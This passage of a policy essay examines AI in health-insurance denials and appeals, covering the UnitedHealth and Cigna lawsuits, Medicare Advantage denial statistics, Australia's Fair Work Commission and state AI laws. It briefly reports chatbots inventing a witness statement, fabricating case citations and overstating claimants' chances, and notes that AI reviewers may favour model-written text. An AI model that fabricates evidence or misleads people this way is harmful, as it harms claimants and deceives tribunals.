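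More recent figures are even harder to link to nH Predict. The 97% overturn rate for naviHealth's nursing facility denials concerns refusals to admit patients in June 2024, but UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. The American Hospital Association, citing a study by federal inspectors, reports that UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health refused rehabilitation and long-term hospital care much more often than other insurers in 2024. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital, and the plaintiffs offered the court no evidence that it does. Evidently, an insurer can have a high denial rate without this program.

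In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace physicians' judgement, but not its source code, data or rules. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027.

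A win for the plaintiffs would show that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who decides, not that any particular denial was medically wrong. One measure of damages in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) is therefore how much members overpaid for their plans.

### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims that do not match Cigna's coverage policies. A medical director then signs the denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time, the same amount five patients would spend if each worked 20 hours on an appeal.

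Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little to a patient, because simple matching software can reduce the effort of refusing a claim almost as much as advanced AI can.

In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients argue that Cigna promised a doctor's judgement but gave them a rubber stamp. Cigna replies that PxDx speeds up approvals and finds claims it has a right to refuse. The California judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits because, in Cigna's summary, they could not identify plan terms that required coverage or prohibited such a system. Two claims survived for some of the patients, one for breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA and one under California's unfair competition law.

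By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Under the parties' proposed schedule, Cigna will reply in January 2027.

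Neither court has ruled on whether software effectively made the decisions. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs needed more than two years to get an order for documents about the program's design, and an AI advocate writing a single internal appeal cannot get one.

### How AI could settle cases sooner

In the contest model, both sides might also prefer to settle. At the original unit costs, the appeal is worth $100 to the patient. The insurer expects to lose $1,900, from a 10% chance of paying $10,000 plus $900 spent on the dispute. Any settlement between those amounts would leave both better off. If AI helped each side predict the result accurately, they could agree before spending the money. But a patient whose chatbot wrongly valued the appeal at $2,500 would reject every offer in that range. An insurer with thousands of similar cases might also refuse to settle weak ones for fear of attracting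 more.

Mello and colleagues see the most promise in requests that should obviously succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, and software could approve many of these at once, leaving reviewers more time for difficult cases. AI could also check that a request is complete before the doctor sends it. Easier appeals could discourage wrongful denials, because an insurer gains less from a refusal that the patient is likely to contest.

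Some companies are trying to decide on approval during the patient's visit. Software compares the doctor's request with the insurer's policy and either approves the request or lists what is missing. Optum Rx, UnitedHealth Group's drug-benefits company, tested such a system in a narrow pilot with the Cleveland Clinic. By the company's own account, appeals fell by 88% and denials for missing information fell by 68%.

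Appeals can fall even when patients don't get the care they need. The Peterson Health Technology Institute gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 physical therapy sessions. The software shows that the insurer would approve 12 immediately but needs more evidence for the rest. A busy doctor might accept the 12, and the case would count as an approval, with no denial or appeal. John, whose insurer cut off his physical therapy, could lose the other six sessions without receiving a denial he could appeal.

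Extending these pilots will be hard because insurers' rules differ. Together, four large insurers require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of them. A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan to let doctors' software look up requirements and receive decisions by January 2027. More than 50 insurers have also promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. Neither step makes insurers agree on what is medically necessary, so the disputed cases will remain.

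### What the denial and appeal figures show

Medicare Advantage figures that KFF published in 2026, which run through 2024, show no sign that AI was causing a surge of appeals or settling cases sooner. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023 and 4.1 million in 2024, and the denial rate rose from about 6.4% to 7.7%. Denials would have fallen if AI were settling cases sooner. The share of denials appealed stayed at about 12%, but would have risen if AI were causing a surge. The number of appeals grew by roughly a quarter, mainly because there were more denials. The overturn rate slipped from nearly 82% to 80.7%.

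These figures don't show why insurers denied more requests, and they come from a time when few patients had specialised appeal tools. The federal inspectors' nursing facility report covers only June 2024, so it cannot show a trend. In it, insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for nursing home medicine.

The nursing facility figures also don't suggest that both sides fight hard. Insurers gave way in nearly every appeal and kept most of their savings through denials that nobody appealed. If another round of review costs the insurer $50 per patient, and the average stay costs $16,000, the insurer breaks even when one patient in 320 gives up. This overstates the saving, because patients who go elsewhere still need care that the insurer may have to pay for, but the insurer still has a clear incentive to add the round.

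AI advocates would weaken that incentive by making more people appeal. Suppose the share of these denials appealed rose from 18% to 60%. If insurers still reversed 95% of the appealed denials, patients would overturn 57 of every 100 denials instead of 17. To cancel that gain, insurers would have to cut the overturn rate to about 29%. The rate would probably fall somewhat because the additional appeals would include weaker cases, and insurers could also deny more requests in the first place. But in Medicare Advantage, every denial that an insurer upholds on appeal goes to an independent reviewer, so insurers could not cancel the gain just by rejecting more appeals. Marketplace insurers could cancel it this way much more easily, because few of their denials qualify for external review.

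## Changing the appeal system

Australia's Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal, hears unfair dismissal claims. Before 2023 it received about 30,000 applications a year, and it expected 50,000 to 55,000 in the year to June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims*. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, thinks AI is the main cause of the increase. To see how easy filing had become, he told ChatGPT that his employer had dismissed him and gave it a few facts that did not amount to a good case. In under ten minutes it produced an application ready to file, a largely invented witness statement, and an estimate that he might receive A$15,000 to A$40,000.

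Hatcher says weak cases have become harder to spot and dismiss quickly. Any reviewer could have this problem once appeals become easy to write. Tribunals can respond by making appeals harder to file or by spending less time on each case. Governments can also try to reduce the number of wrong decisions so that fewer people need to appeal.

### What a careful letter used to tell a reviewer

Before AI, a careful appeal took hours to write, and people were more willing to spend those hours if they believed in their case. Suppose half of all appeals are strong, and 80% of people with strong cases write a careful letter, compared with 20% of people with weak ones. Four out of five careful letters then come from people with strong cases. If AI lets 95% of both groups write careful letters, only half do, and reviewers can no longer learn anything about a case from the quality of the letter.

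*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) measured a loss of this kind in online lending. It used 231,144 loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, a US website where individuals lent money to strangers. Lenders saw financial data, such as a credit grade, and a description written by the borrower. Cong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the descriptions, then trained models to choose which loans to fund. A false positive is a loan that the model expected the borrower to repay but that ended in default.

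| What the model used | Return on investment | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Financial data only | 14.4% | Not given |
| Financial data and original descriptions | 23.9% | 6.8% |
| Rewritten descriptions, model unchanged | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| Rewritten descriptions, model retrained on them | 20.6% | 12.2% |

The original descriptions added 9.5 percentage points to the return, and rewriting them removed nearly all of that gain for lenders who didn't change how they read them. One likely reason is that the rewritten descriptions were more alike. Retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss, which Cong and colleagues attribute to lenders relying more on financial data. But a model with only financial data earned 14.4%, so the rewritten text may still have contained useful information. The gap between that return and the retrained lenders' return could also come from the different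 types of model used.

The size of the loss depends on the measure. The original descriptions raised a standard score for ranking good loans above bad ones only from 74.1% to 75.0%. The results also come from a simulation, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2007, and real borrowers might have used it differently.

The result applies only partly to appeals. A lender tries to predict how a person will behave, and their writing is some evidence of that. Whether an insurance plan covers a knee scan depends on the condition of the knee and the terms of the contract, so a reviewer with the medical records loses little information when letters become alike. The loss matters more at a tribunal like the Fair Work Commission, where a case may rest on the applicant's account of what happened.

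Judging appeals by the quality of their prose was also unfair to people like Dan, who wrote his appeal for a knee scan in his second language. In the Prosper data, lenders funded requests with spelling and grammar mistakes less often. A reviewer who relies on documents instead will treat Dan better if he has his records, but someone whose records are missing may do worse than before.

### Fees, page limits and forms

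A filing fee would discourage weak appeals but might also deter people with strong cases. Claims to British employment tribunals are free now, but claimants had to pay up to £1,200 from 2013 until 2017, when the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*. The court noted that claims had fallen by about two thirds while the share that succeeded had not risen. The fees seem to have deterred people with little money or small claims, whatever the strength of their case.

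A refundable fee would be better targeted. If winners get their $50 back, the fee costs an average of $5 for someone with a 90% chance of winning and $45 for someone with a 10% chance. But both still have to pay $50 upfront, which may be impossible for a patient who already has medical debts.

Long filings have led tribunals to ask for shorter ones. International Business Times UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* describes a health service employee who used the chatbot Grok to draft a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. The employee planned to rely on about a tenth of the allegations but could not say which. Guidance that took effect in June 2026 reminds claimants to be concise, relevant and accurate. In Otago Daily Times' *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants*, a property manager says a New Zealand tenant sent the Tenancy Tribunal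 215 pages, apparently written with AI, to claim $40,000, and received $80 for a broken dryer.

A strict page limit would be easy to meet with a chatbot, which can shorten a long document in seconds. It would be harder for people who write without help and can't tell which facts matter, and for patients with a long history of failed treatments. Limiting only the argument, and not counting medical records, would avoid most of this harm.

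With standard forms, everyone answers the same questions, so polished writing matters less and missing facts are easier to see. An insurer could use its appeal form to ask which condition the patient supposedly failed to meet and where the records show that the patient met it. The form would still need space for problems its designers did not foresee.

Online-only forms can exclude people too. According to the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026), about 73% of dismissal applications came through its website in May. The commission planned to withdraw the paper forms and raise the share to nearly 99%, with exceptions for people who need accessibility adjustments. People without reliable internet access are probably overrepresented among the 27% who applied in other ways, and they may not qualify for an exception.

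### Disclosure rules and penalties

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to say when and how they used it. Under the commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), they must also check that the document is correct and relevant. Witness statements must come from the witness's own knowledge and reflect their own words. If someone breaks the rules, the commission may give the document less weight, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case, according to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance* (2026).

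Disclosing AI use can help a reviewer decide what to check, such as the citations, but it doesn't show whether the case is good. If reviewers become suspicious of every disclosed draft, honest people will do worse than those who hide their AI use. Asking *how* someone used AI reduces this danger, because translating a true story is very different from asking a chatbot to make one up.

The duty to check is hardest for the people who most need help. Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission's New Powers To Handle AI-generated Claims* (2026) reports that they may not rely solely on AI for the checking. It also describes Gregory Baker, a computing academic with no legal training, who won a case against Macquarie University in August 2026 after using ChatGPT and Claude to help organise his evidence. Baker was unusually well equipped to supervise the software, but someone who reads little English could have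 an equally good case and be unable to check the draft.

Courts and tribunals have generally begun with education, then allowed people to correct their documents, and reserved financial penalties for more serious cases, as researchers explain in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. The Fair Work Commission ordered Sadnan Khan, a former Aldi employee, to pay A$1,230 because he relied on AI-generated arguments when he should have realised his claim would fail.

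A penalty can't deter people who don't know that a chatbot invents cases or overstates their chances. It may instead frighten off careful people with little money, for whom even a small risk of paying A$1,230 is serious. For a first mistake, it would be fairer to ignore the false citation, warn the person and decide the rest of the appeal, though lawyers have less excuse.

### Quicker decisions and AI triage

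Australia has also changed the law to help the commission work faster. The commission can now decide suitable cases from the documents alone, and it can stop a person from applying again after it has dismissed their application as frivolous or hopeless (Rishworth, *Reforms to bolster the Fair Work Commission*, 2026). The changes took effect on 7 July 2026 (Fair Work Ombudsman, *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms*, 2026).

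Deciding from documents saves time, but it removes the hearing, which is one of the best replacements for the lost signal. In a hearing, the reviewer can ask applicants about their own statements and find out whether they know the story. Hearings also help people who explain themselves better in speech than in writing, and many of the British disability appeals succeeded because of oral evidence. If the commission applies the bar on further applications broadly, it could shut out someone with a genuine grievance whose chatbot chose the wrong legal claim.

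A pilot at the commission seems more promising. Staff try to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, to explain the law and look for a settlement. The commission's early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way. A phone call can reveal facts that are hard to see in a polished application, but the commission needs enough staff to make the calls, and applicants need to be able to take them during working hours.

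AI triage would sort appeals before a person reads them. The Fair Work Commission is developing a tool that checks collective workplace agreements for missing information and possible problems. Specialist staff then review the results. The commission has ruled out using generative AI to make decisions under the Fair Work Acts, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*.

Sorting individual appeals is riskier. A system trained on past decisions might give a low score to a patient with a rare disease because few similar appeals have succeeded. Where waiting times are long, a low score can amount to a refusal. British employment claims take nearly 60 weeks on average, and tribunals are listing some hearings for the end of 2029, according to National Law Review's *Justice Jammed* (2026). Reviewers could catch such errors by deciding a random sample of appeals without seeing the scores,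 then checking how many of the good cases the software had ranked near the bottom.

AI reviewers could remove the queue, but small changes in wording can alter their decisions, and they may favour text that other models wrote. People who write their own appeals would then be at a disadvantage. A safer arrangement would let software grant appeals but never reject them. People with unusual cases or confusing letters would wait longer, but a person would still read their appeals.

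### More accurate first decisions

All these measures deal with people who have already appealed. Most people with a denial never do, and they gain more if the first decision is right. In 2024, people appealed an average of 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. At those rates, appeals would correct about nine of every 100 wrong denials, and doubling the number of appeals would correct about 19. Halving the number of wrong denials would prevent 50, and existing appeals would correct about five of the rest. People probably appeal wrong denials more often than correct ones, and win more often when they do, so the true difference between the two approaches would be smaller.

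Many of the errors that federal inspectors found looked preventable, because the information the insurer called missing was already in the file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that public agencies use AI to find evidence their staff missed and to detect inconsistent decisions in similar cases. Insurers could do the same, but they have little reason to look for wrong denials that save them money.

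Automatic outside review could supply that reason. Medicare Advantage already requires it when an insurer upholds a denial on appeal. Extending it to every denial would have meant 4.1 million reviews in 2024, which would have cost $410 million at an assumed price of $100 each.

Checking one denial in 100 at random would cost about $4 million. If the insurer had to pay 100 times the value of each wrongly denied claim that the reviewers found, it would on average lose everything it had saved through wrong denials. Patients outside the sample would benefit only if the insurer responded by deciding more accurately. Patients would need no skill or confidence to be included, but the reviewers would see only the file, so a missing test result would still count against the patient.

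Another option is to change who has to prove what. If the insurer had to prove that a treatment fell outside the plan, the patient would win when the evidence was evenly balanced or absent. Missing records, like the bug reports that public defenders could not get, would then hurt the side that chose the software. But the insurer would have to pay for some treatments that the plan doesn't cover because a doctor had not sent the records. It would be fairer for the patient to supply the medical facts and for the insurer to prove what its criteria were, how it applied them and what any software contributed.

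### Help from agencies and human representatives

Caputo also wants agencies to help people understand and appeal decisions. Instead of a form letter, someone refused a disability benefit would receive an explanation that the evidence did not show they were unable to do desk work, a list of jobs an expert thought they could do, and a description of the evidence they would need to win an appeal. The same system would explain the deadlines and steps for appealing.

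This help would arrive with the refusal, so it would reach people who never look for an AI advocate, and it would draw on the agency's file. That could solve much of the problem for people who don't know they can appeal or whom to contact. It would do less for those who expect to lose, because Caputo would avoid giving legal advice by not letting the system recommend whether to appeal. An agency could still tell people how often appeals against similar refusals succeed, since that isn't a recommendation.

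A particular danger is that the explanation might be based on the assumption that the refusal was correct. Lyons and colleagues describe a "flipset", a list of changes that would lead an algorithm to decide differently. A borrower might learn that paying off a credit card would get the loan approved. That is useful if the bank's data are right, but if the card belongs to somebody else, the borrower needs the data corrected.

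The agency also has a conflict of interest, like any decision-maker that supplies an advocate. Caputo warns that the agency could produce explanations after the fact to discourage appeals. For AI systems that explain proposed regulations, Caputo suggests that an independent body check samples of the output for balance, and that a biased explanation could be grounds for challenging the agency's decision in court. Both safeguards would also suit explanations of refusals.

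A tribunal may be a better supplier because it has no stake in who wins, although one with a backlog might prefer fewer cases. The Fair Work Commission's guidance includes advice on how to prompt a chatbot, and Singapore's courts are exploring their own AI tools for people with small claims.

Human representatives can credibly turn away hopeless cases, which neither kind of software does well. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) examines why more people are asking English courts to rule on whether public decisions are lawful. There were 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge suspects that AI is behind the rise, but this is unproven. Guy and Tomlinson note that people who write their claims with AI don't have a lawyer's opinion on the merits to filter out weak cases.

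An adviser who often appears before the same reviewer has a reputation to protect, so their decision to take a case is some evidence of its strength. AI has not made that evidence any easier to fake. But if reviewers relied on it, they would penalise the many people whom legal aid organisations have to turn away. Legal aid advisers' time is probably best spent on people who can't use software or whose cases are too unusual for it.

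### Why a thousand successful appeals can leave a rule in place

Suppose an insurer's software wrongly rejects 10,000 claims a year, each worth $2,000, because of one faulty rule. A thousand patients appeal and all win. The insurer pays them $2 million and keeps the other $18 million. Each ruling settles one claim and generally doesn't bind the insurer in later cases, so the software makes the same error the following year.

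The programming error that misclassified a physical therapist as out-of-network was a smaller example of the same problem. More appeals would put pressure on the insurer, because at some point fixing the rule costs less than handling them, but no appellant can require the insurer to fix it.

Automation makes a collective remedy more powerful. Caputo points out that when thousands of officials decide cases, correcting one official's decision does little to improve the others. If one algorithm decides them all, an order to correct it changes every later case. A court or regulator may be able to give that order, but a reviewer who can only approve or refuse one patient's treatment cannot.

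The US Department of Labor used such a power against a large company that handles claims for employers. The department alleged that the company had denied claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The allegations involved automation but not necessarily AI. The settlement created a fund to compensate people whose claims the company had improperly denied.

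However, collective cases are too slow to help somebody who needs a drug this month. The patients who sued UnitedHealth and Cigna in 2023 are still waiting for a trial. Collective cases also work best when one error affects everybody in the same way. A court can decide for a whole group whether a billing rule breaks the terms of a plan, but not whether each member needs an MRI scan.

Individual appeals could provide evidence for a collective challenge. A supplier of AI advocates that saw 300 denials with the same faulty reason could, with the patients' consent, report the pattern to a regulator. The supplier is unlikely to do this unprompted, because it earns a fee from each appeal and would lose business if the insurer corrected the rule.

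### State limits on AI denials

A growing number of US states have tried to regulate how insurers use AI, instead of leaving patients to challenge each decision. KFF's review covers laws enacted by 28 April 2026. Some states require a clinician to make the final decision to deny care. Illinois, for example, lets only a "clinical peer" refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary and forbids insurers from relying solely on an automated process. Alabama requires AI decisions on prior authorization to reflect the patient's own medical history. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI, including to each member, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect the systems at any time.

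A doctor could satisfy a rule about who decides by signing a denial in seconds. Inspection powers like those in Texas may achieve more, because they let officials look for the faulty rule behind denials without waiting for anyone to appeal.

The laws also leave large gaps. Most of the laws concern medical necessity and may not cover administrative denials, such as when an insurer says the plan excludes a treatment. They generally do not apply to employers that insure their own staff, and those employers' plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity and forbid decisions by software that ignores the patient's circumstances. The federal government is also testing AI for some prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare in six states.

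Congress could override the state laws. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence recommends national standards that would replace "cumbersome" state laws on AI. A December 2025 executive order had set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The framework was still a set of recommendations to Congress when KFF published its review in May 2026. In 2025, Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

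The administration would let states keep general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. It is unclear whether a rule about insurers' use of AI would count as one. A state might have a better chance of keeping its protection if the law didn't mention AI and required a qualified clinician to examine the patient's records before any denial, however the insurer prepared it.
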